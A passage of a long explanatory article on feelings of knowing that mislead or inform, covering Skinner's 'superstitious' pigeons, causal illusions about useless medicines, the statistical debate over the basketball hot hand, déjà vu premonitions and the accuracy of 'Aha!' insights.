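When the American psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons on a timer, they behaved as though they had learned something false. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he kept eight birds at three quarters of their normal weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into place at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed actions so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

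Skinner proposed that a bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. The next meal was then more likely to coincide with the same action, which strengthened the habit further. He compared the result to the rituals of card players who want to change their luck, and to a bowler who twists and turns after releasing the ball. The habits could be very persistent. One bird that had learned to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times after Skinner switched the clock off before it more or less stopped. When he started the clock again, the hopping returned. After he extinguished the hopping a second time and resumed feeding, the bird developed a different habit, walking about the cage. This supports the idea that chance plays some part in which habit a bird develops.

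Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded what each bird did in every second between meals. They fed four pigeons either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged about 8 seconds. Each bird settled into a sequence. Just after a meal, its actions, such as turning or flapping its wings, differed from those of other birds. As the next meal approached, it switched to one action, in nearly every case pecking at the wall that held the food hopper, and kept it up until the food came.

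Skinner's theory implies that an animal should come to repeat whichever action most often coincides with food. In the early sessions, three of the four birds most often had their heads in the hopper opening when food arrived. But pecking later abruptly replaced this behaviour. One bird switched in its eighth session, after never pecking the wall in the first seven. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the expectation of food had brought out behaviour that pigeons naturally direct at food, although they did not think that this explained every case.

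The birds had learned the timing of the meals fairly well. On the varying schedule, every gap between meals was either at most 13 seconds or at least 21. A pigeon still unfed after 13 seconds would get no food until at least 21 seconds had passed, and two of the birds pecked slightly less during this stretch.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found even less variety. Their four pigeons, fed every 15 seconds, behaved almost identically within the first two sessions. They bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped their breasts against the hopper wall. Accidental rewards probably didn't cause this, since they should have produced different behavior in different birds. But none of these birds pecked the wall, so they weren't simply treating the coming meal as if it were already food either. When the hopper was in the floor of a large chamber,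 pigeons circled it as though foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the birds were performing parts of their normal search for food, brought out by frequent meals and the layout of the cage.

On this reading, a pigeon does not have to believe that its hopping produces food. It correctly expects food soon and does what hungry pigeons do when they expect food. Inside Science reports that in 1977 the psychologist Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell results they had caused from random ones. The pigeons did as well as people given the same task. Skinner's experiment is therefore poor evidence that animals easily form false beliefs about cause and effect. To explain rituals at the card table, we need evidence from people, who can say what they think causes what.

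### Useless medicines that seem to work

In the usual experiment, people read the records of imaginary patients one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a medicine and whether the patient recovered, and at the end people rate how well the medicine works. The right answer depends on the contingency, which is the difference the medicine makes to the probability of recovery:

contingency = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause).

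Suppose 24 of 30 patients who take a medicine recover, as do 8 of 10 who don't. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, so the contingency is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the records give no reason to think the medicine has any effect. Yet people who see records like these tend to judge it at least somewhat effective, an error researchers call a causal illusion. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, people are generally good at detecting real relationships, whether a cause produces an outcome or prevents it, and at judging their strength, but they consistently err when there is no relationship.

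Helena Matute of the University of Deusto in Bilbao and other researchers have studied what strengthens the illusion. According to *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, it is particularly strong when the outcome or the supposed cause is frequent. Four versions of the example, each with 40 patients and a contingency of zero, show why this might be.

| Treated patients | Recovery rate in both groups | Treated, recovered | Treated, still ill | Untreated, recovered | Untreated, still ill |
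|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |

In the first version, 24 patients took the medicine and got better, compared with only two in the last. Untreated patients who stay ill also fit the idea that the medicine works. Counting them, the first and last versions each have 26 fitting cases, so they would be equally persuasive if people gave both kinds of patient equal weight. The experiments suggest that people are swayed most by patients who were treated and recovered.

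The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce the same illusion, at least for a while. The rule treats the background situation as a signal too, so it divides the prediction of recovery between the medicine and the background. At first the medicine gains predictive strength because it is present at most recoveries. As untreated patients also recover, that strength gradually shifts to the background. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the proportions in the first row of the table, the medicine's average strength peaks at about 0.3 after 16 patients, falls to 0.23 after 48 and is almost zero after 288.

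*Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) tested this prediction by showing one group 48 cases and another 288. Both the supposed cause and the outcome were frequent. The study found moderate evidence that the extra cases made no difference. This counts against the rule as an explanation of the illusion, and means that more experience of the same kind may not correct a false belief.

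One reason may be that the belief rarely leads to a failed prediction. Someone who believes the medicine works will expect the next treated patient to recover, and will be right 80% of the time. They are wrong only about what would have happened without the medicine, which nobody can observe for a patient who took it. Their confidence in the prediction can therefore be well calibrated even though their reason for it is false.

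People's prior expectations also affect how strongly they believe in a cause that has no effect. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, first trained people to expect an outcome to be either common or rare, then showed them a supposed cause that made it no more or less likely. People who expected the outcome to be common had a weaker illusion that the cause worked than those who expected it to be rare. This is reasonable up to a point, since a recovery is more impressive to someone who thought hardly anyone recovered.

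Outside the laboratory, people also choose how often to try a remedy, which affects the evidence they see. In *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, participants decided which patients to treat with a useless medicine. They treated most of the patients, and believers in the paranormal treated even more. Someone who treats every patient cannot calculate the contingency, because they have no untreated patients for comparison. Believers also developed a stronger illusion that the medicine worked. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* cites several studies in which the strength of a person's illusion predicted how far they accepted superstitious and pseudoscientific claims.

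The size of the illusion depends partly on how researchers measure it. Many experiments use a scale from "no effect" to "completely effective". People who are unsure can err in only one direction on such a scale, so their average rating will be above zero even if they lean neither way. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* makes this criticism in its title. A rating of 40 out of 100 is also ambiguous, because it might come from someone who is certain that the medicine helps a little or from someone who doubts that it helps at all.

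### Attempts to correct the illusion

If people were simply careless, paying them to be accurate should help. *Reducing the causal illusion*, a 2025 study, offered money for correct judgments, but the result was inconclusive. Participants also had to heal as many patients as possible within a budget, and the researchers acknowledge that these goals could have masked an effect of the payments. They suggest that people may already believe they are judging the right way, in which case money would give them no reason to change their method.

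Another 2025 study, *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, told participants that chance had decided which patients received the treatment. This should have made other explanations for a difference between the groups less likely and the equal recovery rates more informative, but the illusion did not diminish. The researchers contrast this with earlier work in which people did consider other causes when these were explicit and plausible. In one such study, people learned that a balanced diet already contains the nutrients needed for good health, which could explain why someone might be well without taking supplements. Teaching people about the scientific method has also offered some protection. Showing people what else could explain a recovery seems to help more than telling them that a comparison is fair.

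### Can a false belief pay?

In 2009 the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko offered an evolutionary reason why such errors might survive. Their argument develops the case of the animal that bolts at every rustle. Suppose that bolting costs a mouse 1 unit of energy, that staying put when there is a cat costs it 100, and that cats cause 2% of rustles. Over a hundred rustles, a mouse that always bolts loses 100 units and a mouse that never bolts loses 200. The nervous mouse does better, although it is wrong 98 times. In general, bolting pays whenever

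probability of a cat × cost of being caught > cost of bolting.

A mouse that could tell cats from wind would do better still, losing only 2 units. The same reasoning applies to possible benefits. If a remedy is cheap and might prevent a serious illness, it can be worth trying even when it probably does nothing.

The argument explains why an animal should act as though a connection existed, but not why anyone should believe in it. A mouse that correctly put the chance of a cat at 2% would bolt as readily as one that overestimated it, just as a market trader can hire a rain cover while thinking the day will probably stay dry. A creature that couldn't weigh probabilities and consequences separately might need an exaggerated belief to make it act, but people can weigh them separately, at least some of the time.

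The argument also fits the laboratory results only in part. A medicine that works is most valuable when few patients recover without it, so by this argument people should be most credulous when recovery is rare. Blanco and Matute's participants did lean that way when they had been led to expect rare recoveries, but in most experiments the illusion is strongest when recovery is common. Credulity is also a good bet only when mistakes do little harm. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold loses very little, but someone who takes it in place of an effective cancer treatment may die. If credulity evolved because such mistakes did little harm in the past, there is no reason to think that the cancer patient will feel any less sure of the remedy.

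## The hot hand in basketball

A basketball player can look unstoppable by chance, just as a coin can land heads five times in a row. Players and fans say that a shooter on such a run has a "hot hand", and they feel sure that the next shot is more likely than usual to go in. The magazine Nautilus quotes Stephen Curry, a National Basketball Association (NBA) star who has scored 60 points in a single game, describing "a tangible, physical sensation" that the ball only had to leave his fingertips to go in.

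People who feel this way could be partly right. Players may have more long streaks than chance would produce, but fans may still overestimate how much a streak improves the odds. Even if both are true, it may be impossible to tell from the sidelines whether a particular player is hot now.

### The 1985 study

The psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). They first surveyed 100 fans at Cornell and Stanford, 91 of whom thought a player has a better chance of scoring after making two or three shots than after missing two or three. Asked about an imaginary player who makes half his shots, the fans expected him, on average, to make 61% of his shots after a make and 42% after a miss. They expected a smaller gap for free throws, which a player takes unguarded from a fixed line, often in pairs. For someone who makes 70%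 of free throws, they guessed 74% after a make and 66% after a miss.

Records of real games showed no hot hand. In 48 home games, nine Philadelphia 76ers players made 46% of their shots after three makes in a row and 56% after three misses. Defenders might have been guarding players more closely after they made several shots, so the researchers also looked at free throws, which are unguarded. Nine Boston Celtics players made 75% of their second free throws whether they had made or missed the first.

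The most controlled test used 26 members of Cornell's men's and women's teams. Most took 100 shots, without defenders, from a distance at which each could make about half. After every shot they moved to a new position along an arc. On average they made 49% of their shots after three or more makes in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that chance could easily produce. The shooter and an observer also bet on each shot. Gilovich and his colleagues found that the bets did not predict the outcomes, and concluded that belief in the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

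Red Auerbach, the Celtics' president, dismissed the study. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017) quotes him as saying, "So, he makes a study. I couldn't care less." But as Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) recount in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, the academic consensus for the next three decades was that the hot hand is an illusion, and economists cited the finding in support of theories about investors who read too much into small samples.

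### The law of small numbers

Gilovich and his colleagues explained the illusion with an idea that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed in 1971. The law of large numbers applies to long sequences. The more often someone flips a fair coin, the closer the share of heads tends to come to one half. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people expect short sequences to be balanced too, and jokingly called this a belief in the "law of small numbers". They also found this belief among academic researchers, who planned experiments with far too few subjects.

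A steady 50% shooter who takes 20 shots in a game has a 48% chance of making at least four in a row. Fans who expect every short stretch to contain about as many misses as makes will conclude from such a run that the player is hot.

The same belief produces the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that tails is "due" after several heads. The economist Matthew Rabin modeled this in 2002 by assuming that people treat chance events as draws from a bag without putting the balls back. Suppose the bag holds five balls marked heads and five marked tails. After three heads, only two of the seven remaining balls are heads, so the gambler puts the chance of another head at 29% instead of 50%.

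Unlike a gambler, who usually knows that the coin is fair, a fan doesn't know whether a player is having an ordinary night or a hot one. If the player makes five shots in ten on an ordinary night and eight in ten on a hot one, the bag model gives three makes in a row a probability of 8% and 47% respectively, so the streak seems 5.6 times as likely on a hot night. The true probabilities are 12.5% and 51%, a ratio of only 4.1. The fan is right to treat the streak as evidence of a hot night, but overestimates its strength. A fan who reasons from the bag model also feels that a miss is due, which works against the hot-hand belief. Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos later worked out the conditions under which each error appears.

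### A bias in the test

In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) identified a mistake about small samples in the 1985 analysis. They began with someone who flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. The three flips can produce eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion of heads |
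|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the sequences contain a flip that follows a head. The proportions in the last column add up to 2½, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%, rather than the one half that most people expect.

The coin is still fair. Across the whole table, eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average is below one half because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH contains two of those four heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes a single tail. In general, a head that follows a head creates another flip to record, while a tail does not, so the heads tend to cluster in sequences where each one counts for less.

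Gilovich and his colleagues calculated each player's shooting percentage after three makes in a row and after three misses in a row, then averaged the differences across players. For a player who takes 100 shots and always has a 50% chance of making each one, this method gives a percentage after three makes that is, on average, about 8 points lower than the percentage after three misses. A difference of zero would therefore have been evidence of a hot hand, and the Cornell players' average difference was above zero.

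Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias using each player's shooting percentage and number of shots. The average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the NBA's best three-point (long-range) shooter in the 2015–16 season was 12 percentage points more accurate than the median one. With the correction, 19 of the 25 players who could be compared shot better after makes than after misses.

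They also compared each player's real sequence of shots with random ones. A computer shuffled the player's makes and misses many times and calculated the difference for each shuffled sequence. The shuffled sequences have the same bias as the real one, so this test needs no correction. Differences as large as the real ones appeared in fewer than 1% of the shuffles.

The bias went unnoticed for thirty years in one of the best-known studies in psychology. Miller and Sanjurjo report that nearly all the researchers and students they asked believed, often with great conviction, that the expected proportion of heads after a head was one half. When a journalist asked Gilovich about the correction, he replied that "our samples were fairly large", so the original conclusions stood (quoted in the blog post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand*, 2015). But the bias is still 8 points at 100 shots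 per player, more than twice the difference he and his colleagues had measured, and it is larger in smaller samples. In a later study of Olympic players who took 40 shots each, correcting for the bias changed the difference from −2 points to +18.

### How streaky are players?

After the correction, the Cornell data do not support the claim that streaks are an illusion, but how well they support a hot hand is less certain. Ritzwoller and Romano found that much of the evidence for one came from a single man, labelled Shooter 109 in the data. He began with nine misses in a row, soon afterwards made 16 of 17 shots, then missed 15 of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Such a sequence would be very unlikely to occur by chance, even in a group of 26 players. When Ritzwoller and Romano removed him, only one of their eight tests on the whole group still showed significant streakiness.

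The study was also too small to measure streaks of a realistic size. Suppose that, for half of all players, shooting accuracy rises by 3.8 percentage points after three makes in a row and falls by 3.8 points after three misses in a row. Ritzwoller and Romano consider this a generous assumption, because 3.8 points is half the gap between an NBA player at the 75th percentile for accuracy and one at the 25th. By their formula, a study would need about 17,000 shots to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, and the Cornell players took 2,515. When a study this small does find an effect, the estimate is often too high, so the true effect may be smaller than 13 points.

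Miller and Sanjurjo argue that there is also an error in the other direction, because three makes in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot. For example, a player might make 65% of his shots during hot spells, which take up a fifth of his playing time, and 45% otherwise. After three makes in a row, there is only a 43% chance that he is in a hot spell, so he has a 54% chance of making the next shot. That is 5 points above his overall average of 49%, so an analysis of streaks alone would miss most of the 20 points that being hot adds to his usual 45%.

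The NBA's annual three-point contest provides more data from a fairly controlled setting, since players take five undefended shots from each of five spots. Miller and Sanjurjo studied 33 players who had each taken at least 100 contest shots and found a corrected difference of 8 percentage points. Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, separated shots taken from the same spot as the previous shot from those taken just after moving. Within a spot, making the previous shot raised the chance of making the next by 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points. After a move, it made no clear difference, even when the player had just made three in a row. The most recent shot mattered most. A player who made two and then missed was no more likely to make the next shot than one who had missed all three.

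Lantis and Nesson suggest that a player temporarily fine-tunes one movement and has to adjust it when the distance or angle changes. This would explain why researchers have found hot hands in bowling and horseshoe pitching, where people repeat the same movement. But their data include few shots taken right after a move. NBER's *Exploring the 'Hot Hand' in Basketball* reports 9,160 shots in total, and only about 1,500 of these can have come straight after a move. An estimate from so few shots could be off by about 5 percentage points either way, so a small hot hand might persist after a change of position.

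Free throws also involve repeating one movement, but the effect there is smaller. Good shooters tend to make both throws of a pair and poor shooters tend to miss both, so researchers have to account for differences in skill that can look like streakiness when players are grouped together. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), a review of research in two journals, describes a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes of an entire NBA season, in which making the previous free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, found streaks in five seasons of free throws. They thought the most likely cause was that players have better and worse periods, not that one success leads to another. Which explanation is right matters little to a fan who only wants to predict the next throw.

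Evidence from games is mixed, partly because both teams react to a streak. In a separate analysis of NBA games, Lantis and Nesson found that a player who has just scored is more likely to take his team's next shot, and that he shoots sooner and from farther away, while the defence guards him more closely. These harder shots could hide a real hot hand in the statistics. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found that some players have more streaks in games than chance would produce, but that the average player shot worse than expected after making several shots in a row.

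### Whether fans expect too much

The fans in 1985 expected a player's chance of making a shot to be 19 percentage points higher after a make than after a miss. Even for three-pointers from the same spot, Lantis and Nesson's largest estimate is half that. For free throws, the fans expected a difference of 8 percentage points, but Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, estimates the real one at between 0 and 2. The coin-flip bias doesn't affect the free-throw comparison, because the data come from separate pairs of throws.

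Simonsohn found the same tendency in the Cornell bets. The correlation between the outcome of one shot and the shooter's bet on the next was 0.40, but the correlation between the outcomes of successive shots was only 0.05. To show how extreme 0.40 is, he simulated an unrealistically streaky player who shot as badly as the least accurate man in the NBA after a miss and as well as the most accurate after three makes. The correlation between this player's successive shots was 0.17.

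Miller and Sanjurjo replied that the bets reveal little about what people thought the probabilities were. Bettors could choose a high stake, which won 5 cents on a make and lost 4 on a miss, or a low stake, which won 2 or lost 1. The high stake paid better on average whenever the chance of a make was above 50%. Someone whose estimate rose from 49% to 51% after each make would therefore have switched to the high stake every time, despite believing in only a tiny hot hand. Simonsohn countered that players whose real averages were far from 50% bet in much the same way. A player who makes a quarter of her shots would need to believe in an enormous hot hand for one make to raise her estimate above 50%, unless she already greatly overestimated her ability.

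The survey also has weaknesses. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that its questions were about imaginary players, and that asking about "after a make" and "after a miss" may have suggested that the answers should differ. They conclude that nobody has yet measured beliefs and streaks in a way that allows a direct comparison, which is a fair objection to any exact figure for the error. Still, the survey and the bets have different weaknesses, and both suggest that people overestimate the hot hand. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* also accepts that fans exaggerate the effect and see hot hands even in completely random sequences.

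### Calling the next shot

Molyneux (2017), writing on a statistics blog, argued that the hot hand has no strategic use unless someone can identify it as it happens. He said he had seen no evidence of anyone doing so in any sport.

The Cornell bets provide a little evidence that bettors could predict shots. Gilovich and his colleagues had tested each bettor separately, which left too few bets in each test to detect a modest skill. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets in *A Visible (Hot) Hand?*, they found that players' shooting percentage was about 7 percentage points higher when bettors had predicted a hit. The previous shot doesn't seem to explain all of this difference. Bets had a correlation of 0.40 with the previous shot, and consecutive shots had a correlation of 0.05 with each other. If bettors had relied on the previous shot alone, the correlation between bets and outcomes should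 have been about 0.40 × 0.05, or 0.02, but it was 0.07. Bettors may also have noticed longer runs, or something about the shooter's movement.

Players also seem to know which of their teammates are streaky. Miller and Sanjurjo asked semi-professional players in Spain to rank their teammates by how much each one improves after three makes in a row. The players had not seen the shooting experiment, but their rankings matched its results fairly well (a correlation of 0.60). Such rankings could help a coach decide which players to watch, but not when to expect a streak to continue.

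A 7-point difference is small for anyone trying to predict a single shot. Suppose bettors predict a make half the time for a player who averages 50%. He will make 53.5% of the shots they expect him to make and 46.5% of the others, so he will miss nearly half the time even when they feel sure the next shot is going in. A bettor who stated those probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.2488, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time.

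## Déjà vu and sudden insight

Researchers can produce two strong feelings of knowing in ordinary volunteers and test their accuracy, which they can't do with Stephen Curry's sense that his next shot is going in. One is the sense, common during déjà vu, of knowing what is about to happen. The other is the "Aha!" that comes with a sudden solution to a puzzle. Both can be very convincing, but in experiments the feeling that comes with déjà vu has been nearly useless for predicting what happens next, while answers that came with an "Aha!" have usually been right.

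### The next turn

Déjà vu is the feeling of having been somewhere or done something before, despite knowing that the situation is new. About two-thirds of people experience it, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Déjà vu links to the future*, and younger people do so every few months. Some also feel that they know what will happen next. The psychologists Anne Cleary and Alexander Claxton tested this feeling in *Déjà Vu* (2018).

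Their explanation of déjà vu relies on the difference between recalling something and finding it familiar. People sometimes recognise a face on a bus but have no idea whose it is. Cleary thinks the same thing happens with places. If a new place has the same layout as one a person has seen but cannot recall, it may feel familiar for no apparent reason. To create this situation, she and her colleagues built pairs of scenes in the video game *The Sims*. For example, a junkyard might look nothing like a hedge garden but have heaps of scrap where the garden has hedges.

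Participants in the 2018 experiments first watched moving tours of some scenes. Later they watched tours of new scenes, some of which followed the same path through the same layout as an earlier tour. Each new tour stopped just before the last turn, and participants said which way it would go, whether they were experiencing déjà vu, and whether they felt they knew the answer. When a new tour matched an earlier one, the earlier tour had shown the correct turn, so even a memory that participants couldn't consciously recall could have helped them do better than chance.

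When participants failed to recall the earlier scene, déjà vu made them feel surer of the next turn, but their predictions were no better than guesses. About half felt a strong premonition during déjà vu, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Déjà Vu May Feel Like a Premonition, but It's Not*.

A shared layout is only one source of déjà vu, and apparently a weak one. In *Piquing Curiosity*, a later study that used the same method, participants who could not recall an earlier scene reported déjà vu for 31% of the scenes with a matching layout and 26% of those without one. The 2018 result is therefore better evidence of what people feel during déjà vu than of what usually causes it.

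A follow-up, *Déjà vu and the feeling of prediction* (2021), compared déjà vu with and without a premonition. Just over half of the déjà vu reports included a premonition. In those cases, people were more likely to say that the scene felt familiar, and they rated the familiarity as more intense. This suggested that strong familiarity produces the feeling of prediction, but participants might instead have heard that déjà vu brings premonitions and answered accordingly.

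Andrew Huebert, Sarah Myers and Cleary therefore varied familiarity directly and never mentioned déjà vu. Dolan (2025) describes their three experiments in *New psychology research sheds light on the mystery of deja vu*. Participants saw some tours once and others three times, then watched new scenes. The new scenes felt most familiar when they shared a layout with a tour seen three times, and least familiar when their layout was entirely new. The feeling of knowing the next turn followed the same order, even in a group that answered no questions about familiarity.

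In the first experiment, with 66 students, predictions were better than chance even when people could not name the earlier scene. The researchers had asked them to try to recall it before predicting the turn, and suspected that trying had helped bring the memory back. When they moved the recall question to the end, another 94 people did no better than chance, although familiarity still made them feel that they knew the turn. If the researchers are right, the feeling can be a sign that a useful memory exists. But the feeling itself doesn't include the direction of the turn.

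The effect may extend beyond virtual tours. In the master's thesis *The role of familiarity in illusions of prediction*, Huebert found that people became more confident in their predictions as the cues became more familiar, with little or no gain in accuracy. This happened even for predictions that nobody could logically make.

### Knowing it all along

People can also feel, after an event, that they had known it would happen. In 2019 Cleary and three colleagues again stopped tours before a turn and asked about déjà vu. This time they then showed the turn and asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how far the scene had unfolded as expected. The turns were random, according to Neuroscience News' *I knew that was going to happen*, so nobody could have known them in advance. Yet people gave higher ratings after déjà vu, especially when the scene felt very familiar. Without déjà vu, their ratings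 leaned towards the scene having unfolded differently than expected.

Cleary proposes that the scene still feels familiar after the turn, and people mistake this feeling for confirmation that they had expected the turn. The evidence so far is correlational, and the Psychonomic Society notes that the researchers left the question of cause to future work.

This resembles hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that an outcome was more predictable than it really was. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the students to remember their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually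 had.

Hindsight bias makes it hard for people to learn how far to trust their own premonitions. Suppose someone gives every event a 50% chance, but later remembers having said 70% for the events that happened and 30% for those that did not. Their real Brier score is 0.25, but their score calculated from memory would be 0.09, which is much better. Someone who often has premonitions during déjà vu could sincerely remember a long run of successes. Writing down each prediction beforehand removes the problem, and Cleary and Claxton in effect made their participants do this.

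### Answers that come suddenly

Psychologists use "insight" for a solution that seems to arrive all at once rather than step by step. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) compared insight with step-by-step analysis in four experiments, each using a different kind of puzzle. In one, 38 people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and looked for a fourth that formed a compound with each ("apple"). In another, people tried to identify the object in a scrambled picture. Participants had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle, and after each answer they said whether it had come by insight or by analysis.

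Insight answers were more accurate on average in all four experiments. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, later found the same with more than 400 people, using the three-word puzzles and two other tests, TriBond and LocBond.

| Study | Puzzle | Correct, by insight | Correct, by analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Three words | 94% | 78% |
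| Salvi and colleagues | Scrambled pictures | 78% | 42% |
| Ellis and colleagues | Three words | 63% | 38% |
| Ellis and colleagues | LocBond | 63% | 34% |
| Ellis and colleagues | TriBond | 38% | 19% |

In every row, the feeling of insight separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree, so it has resolution. But it doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being right. "Aha!" answers were nearly always right on the three-word puzzles in Salvi's experiment. They were wrong more than a third of the time on the same kind of puzzle in the later study, and wrong more often than right on TriBond.

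Salvi and colleagues suggest that insight answers are more accurate because they come from unconscious work that either produces a complete answer before time runs out or produces none. People who work step by step can stop halfway and guess. The timing of the errors fits this account. Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that 34% of answers in the last five seconds of the word puzzles were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and that most of the late errors came from step-by-step work. Part of the advantage may therefore depend on the deadline, since people with more time have less reason to guess.

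Another difficulty is that people chose between "insight" and "analysis" after giving their answer, and certainty is part of what most people mean by an "Aha!". Someone who doubts an answer may be less inclined to call it an insight, however it came to them. If so, the experiments partly show that people were more confident when they were right, and are weaker evidence about which way of thinking works better.

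The feeling of *approaching* an answer is a much worse guide. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (Wiley and Miller, 2026) describes how the psychologist Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate at intervals how close they felt to a solution. They could tell when they were getting close on routine mathematics problems, but not on insight puzzles.

### When an "Aha!" is wrong

People also have false insights, in which a wrong answer arrives with an "Aha!". Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, found them when they asked 70 people to work out how 37 magic tricks were done. Grimmer and colleagues produced them deliberately in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022). They got people thinking about a theme, then showed them scrambled words that resembled a word on that theme but spelled a different one. For example, someone who has just read "pillow", "bed"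 and "dream" might look at the jumbled letters of SLEET and suddenly see SLEEP. Both the theme and the visual resemblance were necessary. The false insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling still gave some indication of whether the answer was right.

An "Aha!" is more reliable when a problem has one right answer. In a study of everyday ideas, 53 professional writers and 45 physicists reported their most creative idea each evening for two weeks. They rated each idea from 1 to 7 and said whether it had felt like an "Aha!", then rated the same ideas again six months later. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two professions.

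| Ideas | Rating that evening | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, "Aha!" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, "Aha!" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The researchers conclude that an "Aha!" makes writers overrate their ideas, because writing has no single correct answer to check an idea against. Another explanation is regression to the mean. Ratings that are unusually high partly by chance tend to be closer to average the next time. Only the ratings that started highest fell, and those that started lowest rose the most.

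Their second study is more convincing because it didn't depend entirely on people's opinions of their own ideas. A hundred people solved three-word puzzles and thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. Two judges rated the creativity of the unusual uses. On the word puzzles, the odds of being right nearly doubled with each extra point of insight. On the unusual uses, people's ratings of their own creativity rose by 0.27 on a five-point scale with each extra point, but the judges' ratings rose by only 0.08. The average correlation between insight and performance was 0.59 for the word puzzles and 0.16 for the uses. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because participants who couldn't solve a word puzzle had to write down their best guess. Such guesses are usually wrong and rarely feel like insights,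 which would strengthen the correlation for the puzzles.

### An "Aha!" from somewhere else

If people treat an "Aha!" as a sign of truth, they might believe a claim more readily when something unrelated to its truth causes the feeling. In *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020), 300 participants judged factual statements, some of which contained a scrambled word, such as "*iliuthm* is the lightest of metals". Unscrambling "lithium" reveals what the statement says but gives no evidence that it is true. Even so, participants rated statements, including false ones, as truer after solving the anagram, and the effect was strongest when the solution came with an "Aha!".

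Most of the same researchers tried this with claims that are hard to check (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*). Participants completed sentences such as "Free will is a powerful *oinliusl*" by solving the anagram, and rated them from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). The average rating was 7.21 when the anagram produced an "Aha!" and 6.35 when it did not. In a second sample of 1,500 people, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52.

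These differences are fairly small, and they don't prove that the "Aha!" caused the higher ratings. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may spot the word "illusion" sooner and enjoy finding it more. The researchers found that the most believable claims did not produce more "Aha!" moments than the least believable ones, but this comparison between claims doesn't show whether people who already agreed with a particular claim were more likely to have an "Aha!" moment on it.

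A further experiment randomly assigned people to different procedures. One group unscrambled the word while looking at the unfinished claim, and rated the claims at 6.94 on average. Another group solved the anagram, then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. They gave an average rating of 5.98, almost the same as the 5.90 from people who rated every claim before seeing any anagrams. The researchers conclude that the "Aha!" must occur at the same moment as the claim. However, the first group also worked out the end of the sentence for themselves, which could have made the claim more persuasive whether or not they felt an "Aha!".

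Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) had already used the term "insight fallacy" for concluding that an idea must be true solely because it came with a feeling of insight. Advertisers could encourage this mistake by putting a small riddle in a poster, and Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, suspects that some already do.

### Ease and truth

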